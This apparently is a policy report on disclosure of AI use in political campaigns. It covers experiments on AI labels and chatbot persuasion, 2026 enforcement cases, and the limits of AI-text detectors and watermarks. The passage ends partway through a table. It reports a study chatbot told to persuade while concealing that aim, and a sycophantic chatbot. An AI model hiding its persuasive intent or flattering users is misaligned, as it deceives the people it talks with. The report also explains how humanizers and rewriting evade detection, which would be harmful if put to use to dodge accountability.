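Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested both identity disclosure and intent disclosure in July 2026. They had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot about one of 60 policies, and described the chat as outreach from a campaign promoting that policy. The bot had instructions to persuade people with facts and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them. It worked in the same way for everyone, but participants received different information about it:

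| What participants learned | Average shift toward the bot's position, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the bot | 12.6 points |
| That they were talking to an AI | 13.1 points |
| That it was an AI, what it would try to persuade them of, and its instructions | 6.3 points |

The identity disclosure was hard to miss. Participants had to spend at least ten seconds on a page with the notice before they could start, and a banner repeated it throughout the chat. Afterward, 97.8% of them remembered it. The disclosure probably made no difference because participants already knew they were talking to an AI chatbot. In all three groups, 98% or 99% said they had been, including those who had received no disclosure.

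The experiment is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a voter believed that a bot named Katie was a human volunteer. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point to a 2025 study by Boissin and colleagues, which found that conversations with AI were about equally persuasive whether people thought they were talking to a machine or a person. If that holds for campaign bots, telling voters that Katie is a bot would correct a false belief without making the bot much less persuasive. The case for identity disclosure, including the notice that the EU's AI Act requires, would then rest more on honesty than on protecting voters from influence.

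The intent disclosure cut the bot's effect by about half. People who received it silently argued with the bot more and found it more manipulative. They also considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it, by about a third of a point on seven-point scales. The identity disclosure did not cause this reaction against the campaign. A campaign therefore has much more reason to resist an intent disclosure than a notice that its bot is an AI.

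One explanation is that people resist persuasion when they recognize it, but recognition alone does not seem to be enough. In the experiment on basic income, people who had the openly persuasive chat were far more likely than people who had chatted about autumn to say that the bot was trying to persuade them, yet the chat still changed their views considerably. A warning before the conversation may work better than suspicion that develops during it.

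The warning in the British experiment was also unusually damning. Participants read that the bot had instructions not to tell them it was trying to persuade them. This detail may account for much of the warning's effect, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cannot isolate its contribution, because everyone in the group also saw the other information. A warning about a campaign bot without such an instruction might have a smaller effect.

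The effect could also be smaller because real voters would skim the disclosure or get used to it after many campaign texts. But real voters could also stop replying, whereas the participants had to complete at least two rounds of chat. The experiment therefore cannot settle the argument among texting companies about whether voters will talk to a bot that is labeled as one.

Research outside politics gives another reason for caution. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested banners on a chatbot that flattered its users and agreed with them too readily. One banner disclosed only that the chatbot was an AI, while another warned that it might agree with users who were wrong. Among 2,610 participants, the labels changed how people saw the chatbot but did not reduce its influence on them. Those banners described a general tendency rather than a particular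 aim, which may be why they worked less well than the intent disclosure. Still, lawmakers should wait for the result of the intent experiment to be replicated before relying on it.

### Labels on video ads

Experiments on video ads have found that labels hurt the candidate. In 2024 Scott Brennen and colleagues at New York University's Center on Technology Policy showed people ads for fictional county commission candidates. There were a thousand participants, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. Some ads carried the label that Michigan required, some carried Florida's, and some had none.

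In Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024), Brennen said the labels hurt candidates who used AI, but that the effects were "honestly pretty small", partly because many viewers did not notice the labels. Viewers marked down candidates of their own party and candidates with no clear party, but not necessarily the other party's candidates, whom they already rated poorly.

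The results for attack ads surprised the researchers. Viewers rated the attacker and the target about equally when the ad had no label. When it had one, they thought worse of the attacker but the same of the target. This is discouraging for a legislature that wants labels to protect the victims of misleading ads, although a candidate who expects to lose trust might decide not to run the ad.

The wording also mattered. Michigan's label described the video as "manipulated by technical means" and did not mention AI. People who saw this label tended to assume the makers had used ordinary video editing. Florida's label named generative AI but did not use the word "manipulated". Marketplace quoted Brennen as saying researchers did not yet know how best to word these labels. The experiment is now more than two years old, and viewers have seen far more AI content since.

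A newer study by the research foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants used a mock ad for a mayoral candidate. According to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*, the foundation made two versions from the same script, one without AI and one in which AI generated the candidate's voice and facial expressions. Different viewers saw each version with or without the words "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence" and recorded their reactions as they watched.

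When the label appeared, viewers paid closer attention and approval fell sharply, even on the ad made without AI. Labels in larger type reduced trust, while many viewers missed the label in smaller type. Viewers more familiar with technology were less likely to lose trust.

The result for the ad made without AI is the most informative part of the study. The label was false, and nothing about the candidate's voice or face could have given viewers a reason to distrust him, so the label itself must have caused the drop. But the label used the word "manipulated", which sounds like an accusation. A neutral label such as "AI-generated text" might have caused a smaller drop.

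The foundation has an interest in the outcome because it belongs to the AAPC, the trade body for people who make political ads. AAPC's *Meaningful Disclosure Framework* uses the research to argue against requiring labels for the mere use of AI. AAPC Foundation's *Disclosed But Not Understood* describes the study as "practitioner-led", meaning that people who create and test political messages designed it. The account in Campaigns & Elections omits the number of viewers and the size of the drop in trust, so it is hard to tell how much the label would hurt a real candidate. Campaign Trend Podcast's *The Disclaimer Effect* calls the study the first empirical research on how AI disclosures in political ads affect voters' trust, but the New York University team had published its results in 2024. Those earlier results make the foundation's main finding more believable, since academics with no commercial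 stake in political ads also found that labels hurt the sponsor.

Labels do not hurt every kind of ad. An industry test of commercial video ads, described in TV Technology's *Study*, tried four kinds of AI label on 900 Americans and found no decline in the ads' performance. People may be more suspicious of politicians who use AI than of companies that use it to sell products.

### Why the results differ

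| Experiment | What people saw | What changed | Does it apply to AI-written text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | A short policy message | No significant change in support, perceived accuracy or sharing | Yes, but the message had no candidate or campaign behind it |
| Wang and colleagues | A news-style article with a picture | Lower perceived accuracy and interest; no significant change in support | Mostly |
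| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | A live chatbot from an unnamed campaign | Identity disclosure made no meaningful difference; intent disclosure halved persuasion | To chatbots, but not directly to emails |
| New York University | Video ads for fictional candidates | Slightly worse ratings of the sponsor | Not directly |
| AAPC Foundation | A video ad for a fictional mayoral candidate | Less trust, even in an ad made without AI | Not directly |

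Separating persuasion from trust in the sponsor resolves much of the disagreement. The text experiments measured support for a policy, while the video experiments measured opinions of a candidate. A voter can accept an argument about bus fares and still think less of the candidate for having a machine write it. None of these experiments put an AI-use label on a fundraising email from a named candidate and then measured trust or donations. Campaigns would probably care most about that result, and a court would need it to judge how heavily a label burdens them.

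The New York University results give a reason to expect that a label on a fundraising email would do the candidate some harm. These emails go mainly to a candidate's own supporters, and viewers in the study gave lower ratings to candidates of their own party when a video was labeled. But a label may do more harm to a video than to an email, because viewers rely on a video as evidence of what happened.

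People also have to notice a label before it can affect them. Nearly everyone remembered the chatbot notice, but many viewers missed the labels on video ads. The small average effect in the New York University study may therefore combine a larger effect on people who saw the label with no effect on those who didn't. Making labels bigger would inform more people, but the consultants' study suggests that it would also make people trust the sponsor even less. Judges in California and Hawaii have also objected to very large labels.

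Whether people believe AI made a message can matter more than its label. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a real photograph or a similar AI image. Afterward, people often could not remember where the picture came from, and many thought the real photograph was AI-made. Labels did little to correct these mistakes. People who believed the picture was AI-made rated the news outlet about 10 points lower and were less interested in its newsletter, even when the picture was real. If voters react to emails in the same way, a candidate could lose trust because her own writing sounds like ChatGPT.

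### Do unlabeled messages gain credibility?

If some messages carry an AI label, readers may conclude that the others are human-made or true. Similarly, when fact-checkers flag some false stories, people may become more willing to believe the unflagged ones, which misinformation researchers call the implied truth effect.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, looked for this effect in images. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six of which had AI-generated or AI-altered pictures, and asked whether the events shown had really happened. Two groups saw labels on three of the six AI pictures. The labels read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. They reduced belief in the labeled pictures by about 0.27 standard deviations and increased belief in the unlabeled ones by about a fifth as much.

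*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, a much larger study with similar findings, reports two experiments in which 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. Labeling only some of the AI images made the unlabeled content seem more authentic. Labels on the images also made people less willing to believe and share the posts, even when the posts' written claims were true. In another experiment, described in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), labels made people more receptive to false claims that appeared with human-made images.

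These experiments all labeled pictures in posts that also contained written claims. They show that an AI label can affect how people judge nearby words, but not what happens when the label is about the words themselves. The text experiments cannot fill this gap, because no participant could compare a labeled text with an unlabeled one. Gallegos and colleagues showed each person one message, and Wang and colleagues showed each person one article.

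If labels on some messages make unlabeled ones more credible, a law that covered only registered political committees could mislead voters. A committee would have to label an accurate email that a model had drafted, while a private supporter could send a false one without a label. Readers who took the missing label as a sign that a person had written the email carefully would trust the false one.

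## Are the rules obeyed and enforced?

Most of the AI-generated political ads that researchers found in the 2026 campaign had no AI-use label, though many did not legally need one. Few people filed complaints under the state laws, and the best-known complaints appear to have led to no penalty by December. No U.S. regulator or court appears to have penalized a campaign for failing to label AI-written text.

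### How many AI-generated ads carried a label?

The most complete figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project (2026), an academic group that tracks political advertising. It published its first count of AI-generated ads in May 2026 and updated the count during the campaign.

| Count published | Ads found | Estimated spending | Share with an AI-use label |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 33 | $19.7 million | 48% |
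| September 4 | At least 164 | Just under $80 million | 31% |
| October 15 | 220 | More than $137 million | 27% |

The ads in the October count ran in 34 states, and 81% came from Republican advertisers (Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). The project had found less than $50,000 in spending on such ads in the 2024 campaign. Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, told Fortune that Republicans use AI more because their party views the technology more favorably (Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

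A week after the election, Deck (2026) reported a higher total of $187 million in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* and attributed 90% of the ads to Republican-affiliated groups. Even that total is less than 2% of all political ad spending in the cycle, which the tracking firm AdImpact had put at more than $10 billion by late October.

The share of ads with labels fell from 48% in May to 27% in September, but this does not prove that campaigns became less willing to use labels. For the May count, the researchers relied on news reports, watched for deepfakes and searched for ads with an AI disclaimer, which favored labeled ads. Their staff had only just begun checking other ads for signs of AI. By September the staff had flagged more ads that looked AI-made, many of which would have had no label. Wesleyan Media Project (2026) found that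 unlabeled ads made up 69% of the ads in the September count and 78% of the spending, so they were not just the cheap ones.

The project's researchers say their totals are too low. They can spot an obvious deepfake, such as an ad in the race for governor of Maine in which Barack Obama pats a Republican candidate on the back while the candidate holds a pile of cash, but they are likely to miss an ad that used AI for a background or a shot of two people shaking hands. Most of the ads they miss probably have no label, since a label would have made them easy to find. The true share of AI-assisted ads with a label is therefore probably below 27%.

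These counts barely measure AI-written text. The project covers ads on television, streaming services and websites, and its staff look for AI in what viewers see and hear, so they would not normally count an ad in which a real candidate reads a script that Claude wrote. The project excludes emails, text messages and chatbot replies. In the study by Gueorguieva and colleagues, a detector flagged roughly 2,300 samples of campaign writing as wholly or partly AI-written, about ten times the number of ads in Wesleyan's October count. A short post and a television ad are hardly comparable, but the difference suggests how much material the ad counts leave out.

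### Many missing labels are legal

*No disclosure rules for AI ads in Kansas, Missouri* (Higginbotham, 2026) reports that nineteen states have no rules on AI-generated political ads. Through October 11, the Wesleyan researchers had found ten such ads in Kansas, costing about $7 million, and three in Missouri, costing about $1.5 million. Neither state required labels on these ads. Adam Hamilton, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Kansas, accused his opponent and a super PAC of using AI-generated images of him, but no state rule required them to label such images. The Kansas Public Disclosure Commission can check an ad's "paid for by" line, but its director told Axios that "we do not regulate the truthfulness of political ads".

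An ad can also legally lack a label in a state with an AI law. Most of these laws cover only realistic depictions of things that did not happen, and many apply only in the last weeks before a vote. Wesleyan counts an ad that shows an AI-generated handshake between two unnamed people, for example, even though the image gives no false impression of a candidate. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame the patchwork of state laws for many of the missing labels. The project has not sorted its ads by whether a law required a label, so the 27% figure is not a compliance rate.

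Some campaigns label AI-made ads where no law requires it. Texas bans certain deepfake videos shortly before an election but does not require labels. Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the US Senate there, labeled an ad in which an AI version of his opponent, James Talarico, rewrites the Book of Genesis. The label appears 20 seconds into the video, according to Dale Leal (2026) in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, so anyone who stopped watching before then would have missed it.

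Campaigns have a good reason to avoid labels. In an October 2026 survey by the AAPC Foundation, reported by Greenwood, 84% of likely voters objected to campaigns imitating their own candidate's voice with AI. In experiments, labels on video ads have also made viewers trust the sponsor less. A campaign that adds a label can therefore expect to lose some support, while one that leaves it off is at risk only if someone complains and a regulator acts. Cases in New York, Oregon and Michigan give some idea of how large that risk is.

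### Bruce Blakeman in New York

Newsday identified at least 17 campaign videos from Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York in 2026, that appeared to contain AI-generated content. The videos, posted between January 1 and July 17, showed Governor Kathy Hochul and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, as thieves, furniture movers and basketball players. Many ended with an AI disclosure, but some had none.

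In May, Blakeman posted a video in the style of the cartoon *South Park* that mocked the two Democrats' energy policies. The drawings were plainly not real footage, but the voices sounded real and said things neither politician had said, according to City & State's *State Democratic Party files formal complaint over Blakeman’s AI use*. The video had no AI label. After City & State asked about it, the campaign added a disclosure to its social media posts but not to the video itself.

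New York requires a disclosure on materially deceptive media, with an exception for satire and parody. In August, state Democratic Party chair Jay Jacobs filed a complaint with the State Board of Elections, accusing Blakeman of breaking the law, possibly with public money, since New York matches small donations to candidates with state funds. Jacobs wrote that the board could not let a campaign "repeatedly flout the Election Law" while collecting those funds. Blakeman's campaign said the videos were clearly satire and accused Hochul of trying to distract voters from high taxes and utility bills.

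The *South Park* video is a hard case under New York's law because its pictures are obviously fake but its voices are not. The statute covers media that looks or sounds convincing, so the voices alone might bring the video under the law. The satire exception may still protect it, since a cartoon in which a politician says absurd things is a familiar kind of joke.

In another, less cartoonish Blakeman ad, AI-generated versions of Hochul and Mamdani stroll through a park and have a conversation that makes them look bad. *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026, Associated Press) reports that the words "paid for by Blakeman for New York" stay on screen for all 43 seconds, but the ad never mentions AI. The campaign clearly had room for a disclosure, since it included the sponsorship line that has been standard in American politics for decades.

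The Board of Elections declined to comment when Jacobs filed the complaint, and no ruling on it appears to be public. So far, a reporter's question has been more effective than the complaint in getting a label added.

### Jonathan Lockwood in Oregon

Jonathan Lockwood ran in the May 2026 Republican primary for Oregon's 5th Congressional District, hoping to unseat Representative Janelle Bynum, a Democrat. He posted AI-generated videos on his campaign's Facebook page without labeling them. One shows Bynum handing a drag queen the keys to a girls' locker room. Another, which had more than 300,000 views by early July, shows Bynum and Governor Tina Kotek threatening terrified children in what looks like a Satanic ritual.

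On May 15, four days before the primary, Mary Doyle, a Democrat running for Congress in a different district, asked the secretary of state to investigate the videos under Oregon's 2024 disclosure law. Lockwood lost the primary to Patti Adair, who won 60% of the vote. The investigation was still open on July 9, according to the public broadcaster OPB, and no result appears to be public. If investigators conclude that Lockwood broke the law, they can take him to court, where he could be fined up to $10,000.

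Lockwood denies breaking the law, which he calls unconstitutional, and points to its exception for satire. He also has a defense because the statute covers only depictions that a reasonable person would believe are real. Commenters quickly pointed out that the videos were AI-made. The ritual video probably did not need a label, since Kotek's eyes glow red, Bynum has claws, and blood pours from the mouth of a goat statue. The locker room video is a closer call, although Bynum wears an exaggerated McDonald's uniform and the doors swing unnaturally on their hinges.

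Oregon opened a second investigation in 2026, into whether a candidate for the Deschutes County Commission had used AI-generated images of herself in campaign materials. This case could be a more useful test than the first, because a flattering, believable picture can mislead voters and is not a joke. The two investigations were the first under the law, although it had already applied during the 2024 election.

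### Michigan's tractor ad

Aric Nesbitt, a Republican candidate for governor of Michigan who later dropped out, released an ad in June 2026 that showed him driving a tractor toward Governor Gretchen Whitmer, who had fallen to the ground. The ad obeyed the state's labeling law by ending with a disclosure from an AI version of Dana Nessel, the state's Democratic attorney general. She says that Michigan law requires her to disclose that AI generated the whole video and that it "depicts speech and conduct that did not occur" (Hermani, 2026, *AI campaign ads are here. Is Michigan’s new deepfake law ready?*).

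Nesbitt used a deepfake of an opponent to read the warning about deepfakes. The ad shocked some viewers despite the warning. A labeling law can require a campaign to tell people that an attack did not happen, but it does not stop the campaign from depicting one.

Other Michigan ads were just as theatrical. Perry Johnson, a 78-year-old businessman who also ran for governor, released a six-minute online ad in which he dodges punches from a Republican rival, John James. Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the US Senate, appeared in an AI-generated video as a superhero who fights crime and rescues a cat.

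By July 13, Michigan's secretary of state had received only one complaint about AI-generated ads under the state's campaign finance law, and it does not appear to have led to a public penalty. There may have been so few complaints because campaigns mostly obeyed the law, because the ads were too outlandish to fall under it, or because opponents had better uses for their time.

### The New Hampshire robocall

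The most famous American case of AI in an election ended with a large fine and an acquittal, and neither outcome depended on whether the use of AI was labeled. On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of people received a call in a clone of Joe Biden's voice telling them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a Democratic political consultant, commissioned the call and said he did so to raise alarms about AI.

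The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which bans sending false caller ID information with intent to defraud or cause harm. The calls had displayed the phone number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. Lingo Telecom, the phone company that carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million for wrongly vouching for the number. Calls by a human impressionist from the same false number could have led to the same fines.

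In December 2024, Kramer was still awaiting trial in New Hampshire (Michigan Public, 2024). In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of all 22 charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. His lawyers had argued that the primary was not a real election, because the national Democratic Party had refused to recognize it, and that Biden was not a candidate, because his name was not on the ballot. Neither argument concerned AI, and the state's AI disclosure law came too late to apply.

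Scott Brennen, the researcher behind the New York University experiment on labels, favors rules that work like the caller ID law. He told NPR that it shouldn't matter whether someone made deceptive content with AI, Photoshop or an actor, because "What matters is the deception that's happened" (Jackson (2026)). The New Hampshire case supports him in part. The law behind the fine applies regardless of the technology used, but so do the criminal laws, and the prosecutions under those laws failed.

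The caller ID law also covers text messages. If a consultant used someone else's number to text voters a false message in Biden's name, the FCC could pursue a similar fine, whether or not AI wrote it. The law does not prohibit a campaign from sending an honest AI-written text from its own number.

### No known penalty for unlabeled text

All the disputes in New York, Oregon and Michigan concern videos or images. There seems to be no public record of a fine, court order or conviction in the United States for leaving an AI-use label off text. A regulator could have settled a minor complaint or sent a warning without publicizing it, but a first penalty of this kind would probably have made news.

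Campaigns have not been penalized for failing to disclose AI-written text, mainly because almost no rules have required them to disclose it. The lack of penalties is therefore weak evidence that regulators are lenient about text. It also leaves campaigns with no rulings to guide them in doubtful cases, such as a forged transcript under New York's law.

The closest thing to a sanction was OpenAI's suspension of the developer of Dean.Bot, but that bot had disclosed that it was AI.

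### Why enforcement is slow and weak

A state that did require labels on AI-written text would have the same problems that regulators already have with video, most obviously that enforcement is slow. Doyle filed her complaint against Lockwood four days before the primary, and Oregon was still investigating seven weeks after he lost. The FCC fined Kramer eight months after the New Hampshire primary, and the jury reached its verdict nine months after that, when Biden was no longer president. Some states let candidates ask a court to stop an ad before the vote, but they need a lawyer, evidence and a judge who will act within days, and by then many voters may have seen the ad.

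The fines can also be small compared with what campaigns spend. The 220 ads in Wesleyan's October count cost more than $620,000 each on average. Oregon's maximum penalty of $10,000 is less than 2% of that. The same fine would be much harder on a candidate like Lockwood, who posted his videos on Facebook, than on a national super PAC. In New York, Jacobs suggested a stronger threat when he asked officials to make sure public matching funds did not pay for unlawful ads. Blakeman had received millions of dollars from that program.

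For text, the low chance of getting caught matters more than the size of the fine. If one unlabeled email in a thousand led to a $10,000 penalty, the average cost of leaving off the label would be $10 an email. A campaign that feared the label would reduce donations might accept that risk.

Many laws also require proof of what the sender knew. This is easy enough when a campaign makes its own deepfake, but some material comes from outside. In the 2026 race for mayor of Los Angeles, a supporter of Spencer Pratt made AI videos that helped the candidate get attention. Nobody could mistake a video of Pratt as Batman for real footage, but a candidate could be unaware that AI was used to write a message. She might approve an email from a consultant, who bought it from a freelancer, who wrote it with ChatGPT. She would not be liable under a law that punishes only knowing violations. Investigators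 would also have to prove that a model wrote the email.

State officials can have trouble enforcing disclosure rules against senders in other states, because their authority mostly ends at the state line. Kramer lived in New Orleans, and investigators traced the New Hampshire calls to a company in Texas. The FCC could pursue him and the phone company because its authority is national. A state election office seeking records from an out-of-state texting firm might have to ask a court in the firm's home state to enforce its demand. Officials may decide that this is not worth the effort for a complaint about one missing line on a text message.

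Disclosure rules are even harder to enforce for private messages, because regulators depend on complaints. Lockwood's and Blakeman's videos were on public pages where opponents and reporters could watch them. The New Hampshire calls were private, but they used a famous voice, said something alarming and went to thousands of people. An ordinary AI-written fundraising text has none of these features. Recipients who don't suspect that a model wrote it have no reason to complain, so a labeling rule for text would depend heavily on campaigns choosing to obey it.

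Enforcement is weakest in federal races. It is uncertain whether states can apply their AI laws to the super PACs and other outside groups that pay for much of the advertising in those races. In the two weeks to October 11, such groups accounted for 82% of ad spending in Ohio's US Senate race and 72% in Michigan's, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). One such group, the Republican-aligned Senate Leadership Fund, ran undisclosed deepfakes of Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia. The FEC could not act because it had no AI labeling rule to enforce and too few commissioners to open a case.

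## Can anyone prove that a message was written by AI?

Software can usually recognize a long email that a language model wrote and nobody edited. It does much worse with a two-sentence text message, or with an email that a person and a model wrote together. It also gives only a probability. To prove who wrote a particular message, an investigator would normally also need drafts, chat records or a witness.

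Deepfake cases depend less on proving that AI was used. If a radio ad plays a governor's voice confessing to a bribe, she can testify that she never said it. But an AI-written email about bus fares may be accurate in every detail. Under a labeling rule for text, omitting the label would be unlawful only because a model drafted the email, and the campaign could say that an aide wrote it. Recipients would be little help, since *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that people who rarely use language models are poor at spotting AI-written articles and overestimate their ability to do so.

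### How detectors work, and how often they are wrong

A detector gives a text a score and flags it as AI-written if the score is above a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false accusations but more missed AI text. Some detectors base the score on how predictable the words are, since models tend to produce likely ones. Others are trained to distinguish human from AI writing using large collections of both.

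In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words. Of 495 passages that people had published before 2022, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as AI-written, while Originality.ai flagged 4%. Each detector missed 1% or less of the passages that models wrote from a short prompt. But when the models imitated an author's style from five writing samples, the detectors missed 10% to 18%. A campaign that wants emails in its candidate's voice would probably give the model samples too.

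Short messages are harder to identify as AI-written because each word adds only a little evidence. *How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) takes a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human texts at 200 tokens, or about 150 words, and calculates its false-positive rate at other lengths. If the average human score stays the same at every length, the rate for a text of *n* tokens is 1 − Φ(2.33 × √(*n*/200)), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. At 50 tokens, scores spread twice as widely as at 200, so the same threshold flags about 12% of human texts.

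Janga and Zhan then tested three free detectors. For one of them, Binoculars, they set a threshold meant to flag 5% of human passages at 200 tokens. The same threshold flagged 29% of human passages at 10 tokens. With a separate threshold for each length, false positives stayed near 5%, but Binoculars caught only 22% of AI passages at 50 tokens and 59% at 200. Commercial detectors do better, though Chicago Booth reports that they also lose accuracy below 50 words. Many campaign texts are shorter than that.

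Humanizers, tools that paraphrase AI text to avoid detection, make detectors' results less predictable. In BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago research brief, GPTZero missed roughly half or more of the passages in most categories after a humanizer had rewritten them, while Pangram still caught most. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, used a different humanizer on AI-written reviews of scientific papers. GPTZero still labeled 87% of these reviews "AI", while Pangram labeled 45% "AI", down from 100%, and another 48% "Mixed". A campaign could try several humanizers until one evaded detection.

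### Writers who learned English as a second language

Early detectors often misidentified writing by non-native English speakers as AI-generated. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a test in which detectors misclassified more than half of a set of essays from an English-language exam. These writers often use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which a detector can mistake for a model's predictable wording.

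*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic texts that non-native speakers wrote before ChatGPT existed. The false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. After native-speaking editors revised the same texts, one detector's rate fell from 17% to 8% and another's rose from 25% to 32%. The study had no comparison group of native speakers, so it does not measure bias against second-language writers, but it does show that a detector's results can change with a text's style even when the author is the same.

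Commercial detectors may be fairer. Turnitin, which sells one to schools, reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in documents under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Nearly all text messages and many fundraising emails are that short.

### Watermarks in the choice of words

A text watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's word choices. After "The weather today was cold and", the words "grey" and "overcast" may be about equally suitable, and a model normally uses a random number to choose between them. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude now makes such choices using a secret key and the preceding few words. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices fit it.

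Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method that picks words by comparing candidates over a series of rounds, with scores determined by a key. The finished text therefore contains more high-scoring words than chance would produce, according to *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025). A simpler method, which InfoQ (2026) describes, puts some words on a "green list" and makes the model slightly more likely to choose them.

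A watermark is better evidence than a detector's estimate based on style, but it proves less than a labeling law would require. Anthropic says a match shows that Claude was probably involved, but not whether it wrote the text or heavily edited it. If a candidate writes a letter in Spanish and Claude translates it, the English version carries the watermark because Claude chose every word. The watermark does not identify the user or the account.

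The lack of a watermark proves even less. Watermarks are weak in short passages, which the EU's code of practice exempts, and a complete rewrite removes them. A campaign that runs a downloaded model on its own computers can leave the watermark out. Each company also has its own key, so an investigator may have to try several detectors. Companies that signed the code must make their detectors work together by February 2, 2027, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026).

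### Why copied words lose their provenance data

Image files can carry provenance data, such as a signed record of the program that made them. Claude attaches one to the image files it creates, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. The record is stored in the file, so taking a screenshot or converting the file to another format can remove it.

An aide who pastes a paragraph from a chatbot into the campaign's mailing software copies only the characters, without any metadata to record where they came from. The EU's code accepts a watermark alone for ordinary text because such text cannot carry metadata. Colorado requires a deepfake's metadata to name the tool that made it, but that rule would be of little use for a pasted email. California's AI Transparency Act, which deals with marking by AI companies, does not cover text, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

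### An illustrative example with 10,000 messages

Even an accurate detector can produce many false accusations if few of the messages it checks are AI-written. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a regulator checks 10,000 campaign messages, 100 of them AI-written, with a detector that catches 90% of AI-written text and wrongly flags 1% of human text. The detector would correctly flag 90 AI-written messages and wrongly flag 99 written by people.

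| | If 30% are AI-written | If 2% are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written messages | 3,000 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 2,700 | 180 |
| Human-written messages wrongly flagged | 70 | 98 |
| Share of accusations that are false | 2.5% | 35% |

Courts attach no percentage to the "clear and convincing" standard in laws such as California's AB 502, but it requires a claim to be highly probable, not just more likely than not. In the 2% case, a flagged message has a 65% chance of being AI-written, which might satisfy the ordinary civil standard but probably not the higher one. In the 30% case, the chance is above 97%, even though the detector is the same. A judge would need to know how common AI-written messages are before deciding how much a flag proves.

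A lower false-positive rate would greatly reduce the number of false accusations. Pangram reports wrongly flagging about one human text in 10,000, which in the 2% case would mean about one false accusation alongside 180 correct ones. Independent tests are too small to confirm that figure. Pangram flagged none of Epoch AI's 495 human passages, but that result is consistent with a true rate as high as about 0.6%. At that rate, a quarter of the accusations in the 2% case would be false.

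Several flagged emails from the same campaign are stronger evidence than one, but not as strong as multiplying the error rates for each email would suggest. As Saha and colleagues point out, a writer's style may cause the detector to make the same mistake repeatedly. The accused also has little to challenge, because a detector gives only a score, whereas a plagiarism checker can show the copied passage.

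### How much political text is AI-written?

Gueorguieva and colleagues come closest to measuring AI use in American campaign messages. They counted an email as AI if the detector Pangram labeled it either "AI" or "Mixed", and 3.7% of campaign emails met that test. The emails averaged 662 tokens and the posts on X only 125, so the results for posts are less reliable. A search of the campaign websites found only one that disclosed AI-generated content.

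The study gives no margin of error. If each of the 2,076 emails were an independent draw, the margin would be about 0.8 percentage points either way. The real margin is wider because one campaign can supply many of the emails.

Detector mistakes add a separate error, which researchers can correct if they know how often the mistakes occur. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) makes this correction for web pages. A simple version subtracts the false-positive rate from the flagged share, then divides by the difference between the catch rate and the false-positive rate. With the invented detector above, 3.7% becomes about 3%. If the detector wrongly flagged 3% of human emails, the true share would be below 1%. The false-positive rate can depend on which verdicts count as AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that Pangram produced many more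 false positives when "Mixed" verdicts were included. If the detector missed more AI text, such as good imitations of a candidate's style, the true share would be higher.

Gueorguieva and colleagues also found that challengers used more detectable AI content than incumbents. Candidates in states with AI election laws did not use measurably less of it overall than candidates in other states, which is unsurprising because most of those laws do not cover honest text.

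*The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (Czuma, 2026) counted punctuation instead of using AI detectors. It searched 146,239 congressional press releases from 2021 to 2025 for em dashes with no spaces around them, which language models use often and press offices traditionally don't. The share of releases with at least one rose from about 13% in 2021–2023 to 24.8% in 2025. Their frequency per 1,000 characters was 1.55 times as high in 2023–2025 as in 2021–2022 (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 1.93).

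The rise also appeared within offices that were in the data throughout, so new members of Congress do not fully explain it. But the study failed one of its own planned data checks, and Czuma treats the result as exploratory. The study covers official releases rather than campaign mail, and it cannot show that a model wrote any particular release, since a staff member who likes dashes may have written it.

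### When a person and a model share the work

Suppose Maria Lopez's campaign wants an email about bus fares. Claude suggests an outline with five points. An aide turns it into 400 words of her own and adds a story about a rider. Claude then shortens the draft to 150 words. One of the failed bills in Congress used "substantially generated" by AI as its threshold. Whether this email meets it depends on what the law measures.

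| Possible test | Would the email need a label? |
|---|---|
| Did anyone use AI at any stage? | Yes |
| Did AI supply most of the ideas? | Unclear, since the outline came from Claude and the story from the aide |
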